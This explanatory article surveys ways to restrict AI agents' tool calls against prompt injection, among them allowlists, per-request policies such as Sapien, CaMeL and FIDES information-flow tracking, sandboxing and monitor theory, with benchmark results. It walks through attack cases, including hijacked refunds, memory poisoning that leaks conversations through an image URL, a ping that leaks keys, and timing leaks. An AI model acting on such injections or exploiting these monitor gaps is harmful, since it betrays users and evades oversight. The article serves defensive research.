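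A researcher interviewed by Wiblin wants to remove the oracle's motive by building predictors that have no goals. Such a predictor could estimate the probability that an AI agent's proposed action would cause harm, and other software could block the action if that probability was too high. A single number, like an answer from a short list, leaves little room for persuasion. The predictor could still make mistakes, and if it gave a dangerous action a low probability of harm, the software would let the action through.

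## How are the actions of an AI agent restricted?

An AI agent acts through tool calls, so designers can restrict what it does without restricting what the model writes along the way. The simplest restriction is a list of permitted tools. More expressive restrictions depend on a call's arguments, what the agent has already done, or where its information came from. Tiffany and colleagues introduce Sapien with a request that shows what each of these adds, "refund the person who sent me money last week".

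### Tool lists and argument limits

A tool allowlist for the refund needs two tools, one that lists transactions and one that sends money. Suppose an attacker puts a prompt injection in a payment description. The allowlist prevents the agent from emailing the user's bank records to a stranger, because the email tool is not on the list, but the agent can still send the stranger the user's savings, because the list does not limit payments.

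Whoever writes the allowlist also has to permit or refuse each tool for the whole task. Tiffany and colleagues had a language model write an allowlist for an agent whose task was to carry out a to-do list from an email. The model left out the tool for sending email because an attacker could use it to steal data. The to-do list called for a reply, so the task failed.

Limiting the arguments an agent can pass to a tool is more precise than only listing the tools it may use. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name in which each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments. One rule might let the agent read emails only if it asks for the 20 most recent, and another might let it send Slack messages only to the user's own account. Conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list or match text against a pattern. Rules that forbid a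 call take priority over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

Fixed limits work well when the request supplies the values, as in "send Ana $200", but badly for a refund whose recipient and amount are unknown at the start. A $500 cap on payments would still let an attacker take $500, and it would block a larger refund that the user wanted.

An organisation can instead write one general rule for all requests. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a rule for a banking agent that allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or that appear in the transaction history. This stops payments to an attacker's unknown account, however the user words the request. A hijacked agent could still "refund" the wrong person from the history. The rule also blocks a genuine bill payment if the account number appears only on the bill.

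NOMOS uses a language model to turn an organisation's written policy into rules, which software then enforces literally. The rules can contain mistakes that a human reader of the policy would avoid. For example, one policy said to authenticate the user before doing anything else, and the model wrote a rule that blocked every tool until then, including the two that the agent needed for authentication. NOMOS therefore checks the rules before they take effect, and in a test with an airline's policy it repaired or rejected 37% of them.

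### Policies that depend on earlier calls

Sapien has a language model write a new policy from each request before the agent reads any outside content. The model drafts the policy and gives its reasons, criticises the draft against a checklist and then writes a final version.

The policy is a pattern for a whole sequence of calls. Steps can follow one another, repeat or be alternatives, and the steps of independent subtasks can be mixed in any order. A step can store the result of a call, and short Python functions can compare later arguments with that result. The refund needs two steps, listing the past week's transactions and then making one payment that matches them.

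Sapien compiles the pattern into a finite-state automaton like those used to enforce text formats, but Sapien's advances when the agent completes a permitted call. The table shows how Sapien would handle an invented case in which Ana sent the user $200 last week and an attacker, Eve, has hijacked the agent.

| Proposed call | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay Ana $200 | Refuse | The agent has not listed the transactions |
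| List the past week's transactions | Allow | This is the first step |
| Pay Eve $200 | Refuse | Eve is not among the senders |
| Pay Ana $2,000 | Refuse | No transaction has this amount |
| Pay Ana $200 | Allow | Both values are in the list |
| Pay Ana $200 again | Refuse | The policy has no steps left |

When Sapien refuses a call, it sends the agent the code of the check and identifies the argument that failed. An agent that made a mistake can use this information to try again, as can a hijacked agent, though the hijacked agent cannot change the check.

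Eve could prepare for this policy by sending the user $1, which would make her one of last week's senders. The request does not specify which sender the user meant, and Sapien does not resolve the ambiguity, so it would permit a payment to either Ana or Eve. If the policy checked the recipient and the amount separately, the agent could even send Ana's $200 to Eve. A policy that required both values to come from the same transaction would limit the loss to the $1 Eve had sent.

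Sometimes a call could belong to more than one step. In one of Tiffany and colleagues' examples, the agent has to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, and both subtasks begin with a search of the inbox. The agent's first search could be for either subtask, so Sapien keeps track of both possibilities and discards one when a later call rules it out.

For other requests, it isn't clear in advance which tools the agent will need. If the user asks the agent to do the tasks on a to-do list on a web page, the first policy only lets the agent fetch that page and leaves a gap for the rest. Once the agent has the page, the language model writes rules for the tasks on it and Sapien puts them in the gap. Anyone who can edit the page can therefore influence the rules. Tiffany and colleagues reply that the user chose to take instructions from the page, and that an attacker who could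 edit it would not need an injection, because they could just add a task. This is a fair answer for a private list, but users would have to understand that if strangers can edit the page, they can give the agent tasks too.

Code cannot check everything that matters. If the user asks the agent to email Alice a summary of some notes, a Python function can check the address but not whether the summary is faithful to the notes. Sapien can use a separate language model to check the summary, showing it only the notes and the proposed email. Text hidden in the notes might trick this model into approving a false summary, but the Python function would still allow the email to go only to Alice.

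A simpler kind of stateful policy bans certain combinations of actions. An agent may have good reasons to read confidential documents and to email outsiders, but with both permissions it can leak the documents. In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), designers list pairs of actions that may not occur in the same session. When one agent passes work to another, the second receives no permissions that the first lacked, and it inherits all the bans. Such bans are easy to state and enforce, but they also block harmless actions. For example, an agent that had read a confidential file could not email an outsider a lunch invitation for the rest of the session.

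### Six ways to build an agent

Designers can add a policy like these to an existing agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues instead propose six designs ("patterns") that reduce the influence of untrusted content on the agent from the start. Their principle is that once an agent has read untrusted content, that content must not be able to trigger a harmful action. None of the six designs produces an agent that can do every task a user might think of.

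The strictest design is the action selector, which picks from prepared actions and never sees their results, so text planted in a file or an email cannot affect its choice. A user's message can still lead the agent to choose the wrong action, but only one that the designers prepared. The designers have to do most of the work in advance. An assistant for organising files would need a ready-made command for every kind of request, and could not read a document to check whether it was about tax. For the refund, the designers would have to write an action such as "refund last week's sender" and build all the difficult decisions into it.

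In plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it sees any results. If a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to John Doe, the plan leaves the text of the email blank until the agent has read the calendar. Text planted in the calendar cannot add a call or change the recipient, but it could change what the email says, for example by replacing the schedule with a letter of resignation.

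The refund is less suited to this pattern because the plan has to leave the recipient and amount blank, and an injection could fill in both. Blanks can also make harmless-looking tools dangerous. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that an agent planning to find and move some files could end up copying private files to a public network drive. The pattern also rules out tasks where the agent has to read something before it knows which tool to use next.

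Map-reduce gives each document to a separate model, which can return only a restricted answer. For an agent that collects this month's invoices, each model reads one file and answers yes or no to whether it is an invoice. The agent then emails the files that got a yes to the accounting department. A malicious file can make its model answer yes, but its author could also have got it sent to accounting by writing a real invoice, and it cannot affect what happens to any other file. This holds only if the model that writes the email does not read the files, because an injection in one of them could then manipulate that model too.

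The same pattern can protect a shopping assistant from fake reviews. Each model reduces one review to fixed categories, such as "good price" and "easy to use", and ordinary software adds up the results. Someone who writes a fake review can then still praise a product but cannot instruct the assistant to ignore a rival. Shoppers lose any information that the categories leave out, and someone has to choose good categories in advance. The pattern also does not suit questions that require reading two documents together.

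*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) describes a more general design, which uses two models. A privileged model plans the task and calls tools but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads that text instead. If the quarantined model finds an email address in a document, for example, ordinary software stores it under a name such as "$VAR". The privileged model can then output an instruction to email "$VAR" without seeing the address, which the software fills in when it makes the call.

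Injected text therefore never reaches the planner, the model that chooses the calls. It can still mislead the quarantined model into returning a false address or summary. The planner also has to work without seeing the material that the quarantined model reads. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest that a programming agent might see other people's code only as a strictly formatted description, with method names of no more than 30 characters. This would block most injections, but it would also remove the explanations and examples that help a programmer use the code.

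In code-then-execute, the model writes a complete program before the agent reads anything untrusted. For John Doe's email, the program would read the calendar, have another model tidy up the text and send the result to John's address. As before, planted text could change the contents of the email but not its recipient. A program can contain conditions and loops, so it can handle a request to notify all the user's regular collaborators without knowing in advance how many there are. But the model cannot revise the program after seeing a result. An agent that answers questions from a database could write a query and plot the answer, but it would not notice that the query had returned data for the wrong year.

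Context minimisation mainly protects against the user's message, which may be malicious or include text copied from a malicious website. The agent turns the message into a database query and then deletes the message before writing its reply. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to offer a large discount, the model no longer has that instruction when it writes the quote. The instruction therefore cannot affect the wording, although it could have affected the query.

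Deleting a user's input from an agent's context can make its replies less personal. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a medical chatbot that summarises a patient's symptoms for a doctor and then explains the doctor's answer. Even if the patient's message is deleted, the summary might still carry a prompt injection. A stricter version also deletes the summary, but the chatbot then cannot relate the diagnosis to anything the patient told it.

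### Tracking where information came from

The dual model pattern has a flaw that its inventor missed. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document he requested at a meeting, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can edit the notes can get the quarantined model to return a different address. The privileged model then follows its original plan but sends the document to the attacker.

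CaMeL, a system by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, fixes this by tracking where each value came from. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025), the pattern's inventor welcomed the correction and explained how the system works. CaMeL is an example of code-then-execute. A privileged model turns the request into a program in a restricted form of Python, and a custom interpreter runs it, calling a quarantined model where necessary.

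The interpreter tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. These tags are called capabilities, and a value computed from other values takes on their tags. Before each tool call, a policy, written as a short Python function, checks the arguments and their tags and allows or refuses the call. For example, if the program takes Bob's address from an email, the tag shows that the address came from a source an attacker could control. The policy can allow the message if the user already trusts the address, and otherwise ask the user.

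In the refund, the bank supplies the sender's account number and the amount, but the sender writes the description. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule that blocks any payment whose recipient or amount comes from an untrusted source. If designers tag only the description as untrusted and the bank's fields as trusted, the rule allows the refund but blocks payment to an account number hidden in the description. Tagging the whole record as untrusted would make the rule block every refund.

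CaMeL has to restrict its programs so that the interpreter can follow them. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), the programs cannot define their own functions or use recursion, in which a function calls itself. Untrusted content can affect which of a program's permitted branches runs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents, calls this "branch steering". For example, a program might file a complaint if an email is angry and otherwise send a polite acknowledgement, so the email's author can choose which it does.

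The tracking can miss such an influence. Suppose a program sets a variable to "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an untrusted email mentions a refund. If the email doesn't mention one, the variable stays at "no". Its value still depends on the email, but the interpreter may label it trusted because no value from the email went into it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* reports this gap and calls for a stronger interpreter.

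CaMeL also checks calls only as the program reaches them. In an example from Nikolaou and colleagues, a security team requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the program has no step for getting approval, CaMeL detects this only at the end of what may be a long analysis. CaMeLoT converts the program into a finite-state model and checks every path through it before the agent calls any tool. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT sends a description of it to the privileged model, which can add the missing step.

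Checking whole paths can also enforce rules that require an action. For example, the security team might require the agent to resolve or escalate every incident before it finishes. A monitor that only allows or refuses calls cannot enforce this rule, because the agent can leave an incident open by doing nothing.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible system called FIDES. Information-flow control means labelling data and using the labels to decide where the data may go. FIDES uses one label for integrity, which records whether an attacker could have written the data, and another for confidentiality, which records who may read it. If Ana, Ben and Cara may read one document, and Ben, Cara and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both. If an attacker could have written either document, the summary's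 integrity label records that too, because the attacker could have influenced the summary.

Two kinds of rule use these labels. One allows consequential actions, such as payments, only when no untrusted content influenced the decision to take them. The other lets the agent send data only to people who are allowed to read it. Under the second rule, an injection can still make the agent send an email, but it can't use that email to send secrets to the attacker.

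Once a simple agent with these labels has read an email from outside, its whole conversation counts as untrusted and it can no longer take consequential actions. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results from the planning model and giving it a variable name instead, as in the dual model pattern. It hides only results that would lower the conversation's label, so the planner can still read trusted results and use them to choose its next call. CaMeL's planner, by contrast, writes its whole program before it sees any results.

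Costa and colleagues illustrate this with three tasks. In the first, the user wants three emails forwarded to a colleague on Slack, and the planner issues a request to send the contents of a variable without reading the emails. In the second, the user wants a summary sent instead, so a quarantined model writes one and stores it in another variable. An injection could make the summary blank but could not change who receives it.

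The third task is to create a calendar event if any of the emails contains a meeting request. The planner needs information from the untrusted emails before it can decide what to do. FIDES uses constrained decoding to limit the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, then shows that answer to the planner. The answer carries at most one bit, which is too little for an instruction. If it is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and guests into a variable, and the planner creates the event without seeing those details. An attacker can add a false meeting to the calendar but cannot make the planner do anything else.

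FIDES includes in its labels how much information an answer can carry. A policy can let the planner act on an untrusted yes or no, or on a choice from a short list, but not on untrusted free text. Designers still have to decide which choices are safe to leave to an attacker. An untrusted yes or no is acceptable for deciding whether to add a calendar event, but not for deciding whether to pay a $50,000 bill.

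Information can also pass through several agents or steps before it causes harm. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor called FORGE, which builds a graph linking each message, tool call and result to whatever may have influenced it. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's document containing an injection, then an internal file, and then tries to email an outsider. FORGE traces the email back through the graph and blocks it because it depends on both an untrusted source and a secret one. It would allow an email that depended only on a public document.

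Tiffany and colleagues object that information-flow systems do little about an agent's own mistakes. If the agent in the refund example reads only trusted bank records but misreads $200 as $2,000, the labels would not stop the payment. Sapien's policy would stop it because $2,000 is not in the list. But Sapien does not track whether an email to an approved address contains a secret. An agent could use both kinds of restriction, since they prevent different errors.

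### Widening permissions only with approval

A policy written from the user's request may be too narrow. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the user asks an agent to do the tasks in Alice's email "TODOs for the week". Progent's first policy lets the agent search only for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent emails to be posted to the user's Slack, which requires tools that the policy forbids.

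Progent has a language model propose a new policy as information arrives. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, then checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one would not. The new policy needs approval if there is such a call, and otherwise takes effect automatically. Shi and colleagues call this "monotonic confinement", because the set of permitted calls can only shrink between approvals.

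In the example, adding tools for reading email and posting to Slack expands the policy, and the user approves the change. The agent then looks up the user's Slack name, and Progent automatically narrows the policy so that messages can go only to that name. One of the recent emails contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. Even if the injection leads the model to propose a policy that allows this, the solver detects the new permission and the user can refuse it.

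The solver cannot judge whether an expansion is a good idea. Alice's instructions and the attacker's both arrived by email, and only the user knows that the agent should follow one of them. Progent can also refuse or accept all expansions automatically, or accept them for certain tools. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results may loosen the policy by influencing its updates. The approval step does not prevent this when Progent accepts expansions automatically.

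There is a different gap in the refund example. The user's request does not name an account, so Yu and colleagues point out that a policy based only on the request cannot specify the recipient. Suppose the first policy allows payments to anyone. After the agent has read the transactions, the model may propose a policy that allows payments only to Ana, which takes effect without approval because it is narrower. But if an injection in a payment description leads the model to propose Eve instead, that policy is also narrower and takes effect in the same way. The guarantee still holds, because the first policy already allowed payments to Eve, but it is only as useful as the last policy that someone approved with care.

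### Isolation from the network and files

Every mechanism so far relies on software that can determine from a tool call whether to allow it. Isolation, or sandboxing, instead limits what the call can affect. The agent's tools run in an environment with access only to certain files and network connections, and the operating system or network enforces these limits. A tool that runs any Python program is very hard to control by checking its arguments, but without a network connection even a malicious program cannot send data to an attacker's server.

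Isolation can also block actions that bypass a monitor. Progent, for example, can run as a proxy that checks calls on their way to outside tools. This requires no changes to the agent, but Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy cannot control tools built into the agent. Isolation limits the agent's environment, so it applies to those tools too.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend sandboxing for every agent, whichever pattern it follows. They also suggest replacing general commands with safer versions. The standard "find" command, for instance, can run other programs on the files it finds, so an agent should get a tool that only searches. In one of their examples, an agent that analyses company databases runs its generated Python code in a sandbox with only the connections it needs, and the database applies its own access rights. The code could still put private data in a chart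 for a user who should not see it.

Isolation is coarse because it usually controls a connection without checking what passes through it. An agent that has to send email needs access to a mail server. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an injection can then make the agent put sensitive data in an ordinary-looking email. Blocking the connection would also block legitimate email. For the refund, blocking every connection except the one to the bank would keep the agent from sending the user's records elsewhere, but it would not stop a payment to Eve.

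Files created in a sandbox can still cause harm when they are used outside it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a programming agent that cannot install a malicious software package itself, so it adds a line of code that requires the package. The program then fails to run, and the user installs the package to fix the error.

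## What exactly is guaranteed, and on what assumptions?

In that example, the sandbox worked as designed, because nobody had guaranteed anything about what the user would install. To judge a guarantee, people need to know exactly which rule the software enforces and what could make enforcement fail.

### Three conditions for a monitor

The conditions for a reference monitor come from a panel that advised the US Air Force in 1972 on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the panel's view that the main danger was a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write and run programs. A hijacked agent is in much the same position.

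Anderson gave a reason for each condition. The monitor must be tamperproof, because an attacker who can change it can make it allow anything. Every program must go through it, because any program that doesn't becomes part of the security system and has to be just as trustworthy. The monitor must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise they cannot know that it works in every case.

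The monitor on one of the Air Force's Honeywell computers was far too large to analyse completely. The hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory, but suspended this check while the operating system was doing work for the program. The operating system was therefore part of the monitor, and it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions.

Guarantees for agents also depend on software outside the monitor. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and elsewhere, includes the operating system and the sandbox among the parts that must work correctly, so even a monitor of a few hundred lines depends on them. The agent must also be unable to change the monitor's rules. For example, a programming agent with permission to edit every file on a computer might edit its own allowlist. Palumbo and colleagues exclude from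 FORGE's guarantee any policy that would let the agent change the rules.

Making every action go through the monitor is also hard, because agents can affect the world in ways that do not look like actions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives computer-checked proofs about several defences. One assumption is that showing the user a reply has no observable side effect, such as loading an image. The assumptions fail if the agent carries memories from one session to the next, or uses a browser that the monitor does not control.

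*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's macOS app in which a malicious document or website could plant instructions in the app's long-term memory. The app would then send the user's later conversations to the attacker by putting them in the web address of an invisible image.

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) proves a guarantee that holds even if the agent is deliberately deceptive, but only if the monitor sees every relevant action before it happens. For example, the monitor must check web requests before they are encrypted, while it can still read them.

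### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect monitor can enforce only some rules. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) considers monitors that watch a program and halt it when its next step would break a rule. Such a monitor's decision can depend on what the program has done and is about to do, but not on what it would do later. It can therefore enforce only safety properties, which are rules that something bad never happens. A program that breaks one of these rules does so at a definite step, and the monitor can halt it before that step.

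A liveness property requires something good to happen eventually, such as the agent finishing its task. Schneider's example is a seller who must provide a service once a customer has paid. A monitor can block the seller from doing anything else first, but it cannot make the seller act. However long the seller waits, the rule is never definitely broken, because the service might still come.

Adding a deadline does not help much. If the seller has ten minutes, the seller breaks the rule at a definite moment, but halting the seller's program cannot prevent this because time keeps passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, extended Schneider's theory to separate events that a monitor can prevent from events it can only observe.

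*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the theory to agents, using the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If the monitor allows a payment, the agent may stop before confirming it, and the monitor can't get the money back. Refusing the payment may block an agent that would have sent the confirmation.

A monitor that can delay actions is more powerful than one that can't. *Kairos* (2026) describes one that holds an agent's actions in a staging area and decides later whether to release them. If a rule requires a written confirmation for every payment, such a monitor could hold a payment until the agent has written the confirmation, then release both. But if the agent never writes one, the monitor enforces the rule by never releasing the payment, and the user's bill stays unpaid.

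### Why leaks are harder to detect

Once an agent has stopped, a complete record of what it did usually shows whether it finished the task, but may not show whether it leaked a secret. Schneider pointed out that whether a secret leaked depends partly on what the program would have done if the secret had been different, which a record of one run cannot show.

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that may tell colleagues when the user is free, but not why the user is busy. Suppose the user is busy all morning and free at two and four. The assistant offers two o'clock if the morning appointment is a confidential interview, and four o'clock if it is an ordinary meeting. Both offers are truthful and within the rules, but a colleague who knows the pattern can tell from the time offered whether the user has an interview.

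Pandey and colleagues proved that a monitor that examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm cannot detect any leak of this kind. Any single offer could have come from an assistant that ignored the reason for the appointment, so a monitor that blocked it would sometimes block an assistant that leaked nothing. In their tests, nine language models approved nearly every action in such a leak when judging each action separately, but detected the leak when shown both runs together.

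A monitor can still prevent leaks if its designers accept false alarms. For example, it could block all messages to colleagues once the assistant has read the reasons, but then the assistant could not arrange the meeting. Schneider noted that monitors said to prevent information flow in fact enforce a stricter rule of this sort. FIDES and FORGE, which attach labels to data, have the same drawback, because they can block an email that might depend on a secret even if it does not.

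One could also run the assistant again with a different reason for the appointment and see whether it offers a different time. Because a language model's output is partly random, this would take several runs and give only statistical evidence. For this task, it would be simpler to remove the reasons from the calendar before the assistant reads it, so that it cannot leak them.

### What Sapien assumes and excludes

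Sapien, the Google system that writes a policy for each request, shows how these limits apply to a real design. Tiffany and colleagues allow for an attacker who controls the agent completely, but they make four assumptions about everything else. The table shows how each assumption could fail in an invented example where a user asks the agent to refund last week's sender.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
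|---|---|
| The request comes from the user | Someone else types a request while the user is logged in |
| The policy writer is sound | The model writes a rule that checks the amount but not the recipient |
| The tools behave as documented | The payment tool pays twice when the bank is slow to respond |
| Every tool call goes through the monitor | The agent pays through the bank's website in a separate browser |

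Engineers can do a lot about three of these by securing logins, testing tools and closing off other routes. The policy writer is harder to secure because its policy has to reflect what the user wanted. Tiffany and colleagues call this requirement an "invariant", a computing term for something that is always true, but they put the word in quotation marks and describe it as informal. Keeping outside content away from the policy writer shuts out most attackers, but it doesn't prevent honest mistakes. An attacker can also still reach the policy writer if the user pastes a suspicious email into the request.

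Tiffany and colleagues also list what Sapien does not try to prevent. It does not check whether the user's request is harmful or mistaken, so the policy will permit a scam email or the deletion of the wrong file if the user asks for it. The model's safety training or a separate filter has to refuse the scam email. A vague request such as "handle my inbox" leads to a broad policy that a hijacked agent can exploit. Anyone who wants a person to confirm large payments has to add that step separately.

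Sapien also does nothing if an injection persuades the agent to stop working, as one would expect from Schneider's result. It does not prevent leaks through the order or timing of permitted calls.

### The written rule and the intended one

A company might want its agent to pay only known payees. Software can enforce this exactly by checking each account number against a list. The company presumably also wants the agent to pay only what the company owes, but that amount depends on whether the goods arrived, what price the two sides agreed on and whether someone has already paid.

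Designers can often find a rule that comes close to what the user intends. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", Tiffany and colleagues give a policy that allows payments only to Acme and only for an amount that matches an invoice. The policy does not stop the agent from paying an invoice that Acme sent by mistake, because the software checks whether the invoice exists, not whether the user owes the money.

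Ray similarly distinguishes a daily spending cap, which software can check exactly, from a ban on emailing personal information to strangers. Software can check the recipient against a list, but deciding whether the text contains personal information requires a judge. Any available judge will sometimes be wrong, so the guarantee depends on the judge's error rate.

In Tiffany and colleagues' tests, more than four-fifths of the attacks that Sapien's policies would have allowed depended on meaning in this way. One of the attackers' goals was to change a rejection in a summary of interview feedback into a strong recommendation to hire. A rule limiting the agent to the summary file does not prevent this.

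Rules can also fail because the people who wrote them overlooked something. Schneider warned that a ban on sending messages after reading a file works only if the rule writers have identified every way to send a message, including obscure ones. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that Claude Code once had this problem. It asked for a person's approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but let the agent run "ping", which tests whether another computer is reachable, without approval. An attacker could hide instructions in a code file telling the agent to read secret keys and ping an address containing them. Looking up the address sent the keys to the attacker's server.

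### Who checks a policy that a language model wrote?

In Sapien, the model that writes a policy also checks it. Tiffany and colleagues consider not having to write or audit policies by hand an advantage, but some errors got through in their tests. One policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could change, but not who the new recipient could be. Another misnamed an argument, so the real argument had no limit. Comparing the policy with the tool's definition would have caught the second error, but not the first.

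A formal proof can show that a policy passes a set of checks, but not that the checks match what the written requirement means. *RAISE* (2026) describes a process in which a solver produces such a proof, but software generates the checks from the same written requirement as the policy. A language model reviews a sample for mismatches, and people review part of that sample. *ToolGuardian* (2026), which describes another rule-based system, makes the related point that "determinism is not the same as correctness", since a wrong rule gives the same wrong answer every time.

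Palumbo and colleagues go further in checking policies that a model has translated into formal rules. Their process breaks the original text into numbered requirements and links every rule to one of them, which exposes missing requirements and unexplained rules. A model then translates each rule back into English without seeing the original, so the two versions can be compared. The process also tests the rules on recorded conversations and compares the results with a language model's interpretation of the policy.

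The translator and this last judge are the same model, so a mistake they share will go unnoticed. Palumbo and colleagues translated an airline's policy five times and tested each version five times on each of three tasks. With two of the five versions, the agent did as well as with a human-written policy. This is encouraging, but the test measured completed tasks, and a policy that is too loose can score well if the agent doesn't attempt anything the policy should block.

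*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls for formal verification of generated policies, but says that checking whether a policy captures what people intended is still an open research problem. For now, human review makes most sense for an organisation's standing rules, because one careful review can protect thousands of later tasks. It is less practical for Sapien, which writes a new policy for every request, because few users would read a page of Python before letting an agent refund $200.

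### Two defences with the same score

If people can't tell what a defence guarantees, they may rely on its test results instead. *The Same Zero* (Yin, 2026) shows why this can mislead them. Yin built a small test with 30 malicious scenarios and 20 legitimate ones. Each malicious scenario had 12 versions, making 360 attacks. The agent, running on the DeepSeek-chat model, could transfer money in a test ledger, send email to a test outbox, delete files and post comments. An attack counted as a success only if it changed something.

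Yin compared two pairs of defences. The first pair was a prompt and a filter for words such as "transfer" and "delete". The prompt told the model to ignore instructions in outside content and never to take high-risk actions unless the user explicitly asked. The second pair was a gate that blocked high-risk actions unless the platform had recorded the user's confirmation, and limits on the arguments of each call. The model could not write to the platform's record, and the gate ignored any text claiming that the user had confirmed.

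| Defences | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks in which the model proposed a high-risk action | Legitimate actions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 49.2% | 20 of 20 |
| Prompt and word filter | 0% | 23.3% | 0 of 20 |
| Gate and argument limits | 0% | 49.7% | 20 of 20 |

With the gate, the model went along with the attacker about half the time, and the software stopped it every time. With the prompt, the model responded to attacks and legitimate requests alike by refusing or by proposing an action with important details missing, so nothing happened. The prompt caused the legitimate actions to fail, because the word filter alone let them all through, along with 20% of the attacks. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, produced the same pattern.

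Neither score of zero proves much by itself. If we count only the 30 separate scenarios, a score of zero is compatible at 95% confidence with a true success rate of almost 10%. Anderson's panel similarly thought that when a "tiger team" failed to break into an Air Force computer, this showed only that the computer's security was unknown.

We have better reason to think the gate is safe because we know why it worked. But it still depends on the recorded confirmations being genuine. Yin cites a similar system that blocked every attack until testers forged 10% of the confirmations, after which 8.8% of attacks succeeded.

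Yin expects a strong enough attack to break the model's refusals, but never broke them in the main test. The refusals held against an attacker who had read the prompt, and the prompt alone held through seven rounds of attacks, which Yin's attacker rewrote after each failure. The argument that these defences offer a weaker guarantee is sound, but it rests on how they work, not on these results.

The results were also less clear-cut on a test that Yin had not designed. In the banking part of AgentDojo, a widely used set of prompt-injection tests, 25 of 576 attacks succeeded with no defences, 11 with the prompt-based defences and 3 with the gate and limits. The difference between 11 and 3 could be due to chance. The prompt-based defences no longer stopped the agent from doing useful work. It completed 87.7% of its tasks with them, compared with 79.7% under the gate. In AgentDojo's other three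 areas, the gate made no significant difference to the number of successful attacks.

All three attacks that got past the gate changed the user's password. The software checked recipients against an approved list, and a password change has no recipient, so the software allowed it. Yin found a similar gap in the rule for email. The software looked for a field called "recipient", but AgentDojo's email tool calls it "recipients", so the software never checked who would receive an email.

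The approved list for payments had six account numbers. In one legitimate task, the user asked the agent to pay a new landlord, whose account number was also the attacker's in other tasks. The gate blocked the rent payment because the number was not on the list, but adding it would have let through every payment to the attacker.

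## How many attacks do the restrictions stop, and how much useful work do they block?

The attack success rate would not show the blocked rent payment, so to judge a restriction we also need to know its utility, meaning how much useful work the agent can still do. Most studies of agent restrictions measure both on AgentDojo.

AgentDojo has 97 tasks in four invented settings: a bank account, a Slack workspace, travel booking, and an office with email, a calendar and files. Most tasks take an agent no more than five turns, and each setting has 11 to 28 tools. AgentDojo also lists attackers' goals for each setting, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every goal with every task in the same setting gives 949 attacks.

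Toolathlon has 108 longer tasks, which take dozens of turns. Its agents work with local files and 32 applications, including GitHub and Notion, which together offer more than 600 tools. Toolathlon includes no attacks, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote 212 to test Sapien, their system that writes a policy for each request. These attacks target the tools and data that each task needs. In one task, the agent plans a student's walk across a campus, and the attacker wants the route to go through dangerous construction zones.

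### When the attacker already controls the agent

Researchers usually plant an injection and see whether the agent carries it out. If the attack fails, either the policy blocked it or the model ignored it. Tiffany and colleagues ruled out the second explanation by assuming the attacker already controlled the agent. They also assumed the attacker could fool any language model that read untrusted content, including those that Sapien uses to check things like the accuracy of a summary. They then asked whether the policy permitted any sequence of tool calls that would reach the attacker's goal.

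The researchers counted an attack as blocked if the policy completely forbade a tool the attack needed, and as successful if the policy allowed AgentDojo's own example of the attack. For other cases, a Gemini model searched for a way to carry out the attack that the policy would allow, and the researchers judged the remaining cases by hand. They could have missed a way through, so their figures are careful estimates, not proofs.

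With no policy, every attack is assumed to succeed. On AgentDojo, a tool allowlist that a language model wrote for each task blocked 82.7–86.8% of the attacks, depending on the model, and Sapien blocked 93.2–95.2%. On Toolathlon, with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the allowlist blocked 32.4% and Sapien 64.6%. In a smaller Toolathlon test with 40 attacks, Sapien's results varied more, from 62.5% with Claude Sonnet 5 to 85.0% with Claude Opus 5.

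A tool allowlist does well on AgentDojo because many of the attacks need a tool that the user's task does not, but it does badly on Toolathlon, where the attacks use the task's own tools. A determined attacker would also choose tools the agent was likely to have, so the Toolathlon figures are probably a better estimate of how an allowlist would perform in practice.

Of the attacks that Sapien allowed, 82.1% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depend on the meaning of content. Usually the attacker changes what the agent writes in a file or message that the task requires. In other cases, the user has told the agent to follow instructions in a document that the attacker can edit. One of AgentDojo's attack goals, making the agent say a certain sentence to the user, requires no tool call and accounts for 36% of the AgentDojo attacks that got through. Without this goal, Sapien would have blocked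 about 96% of AgentDojo attacks.

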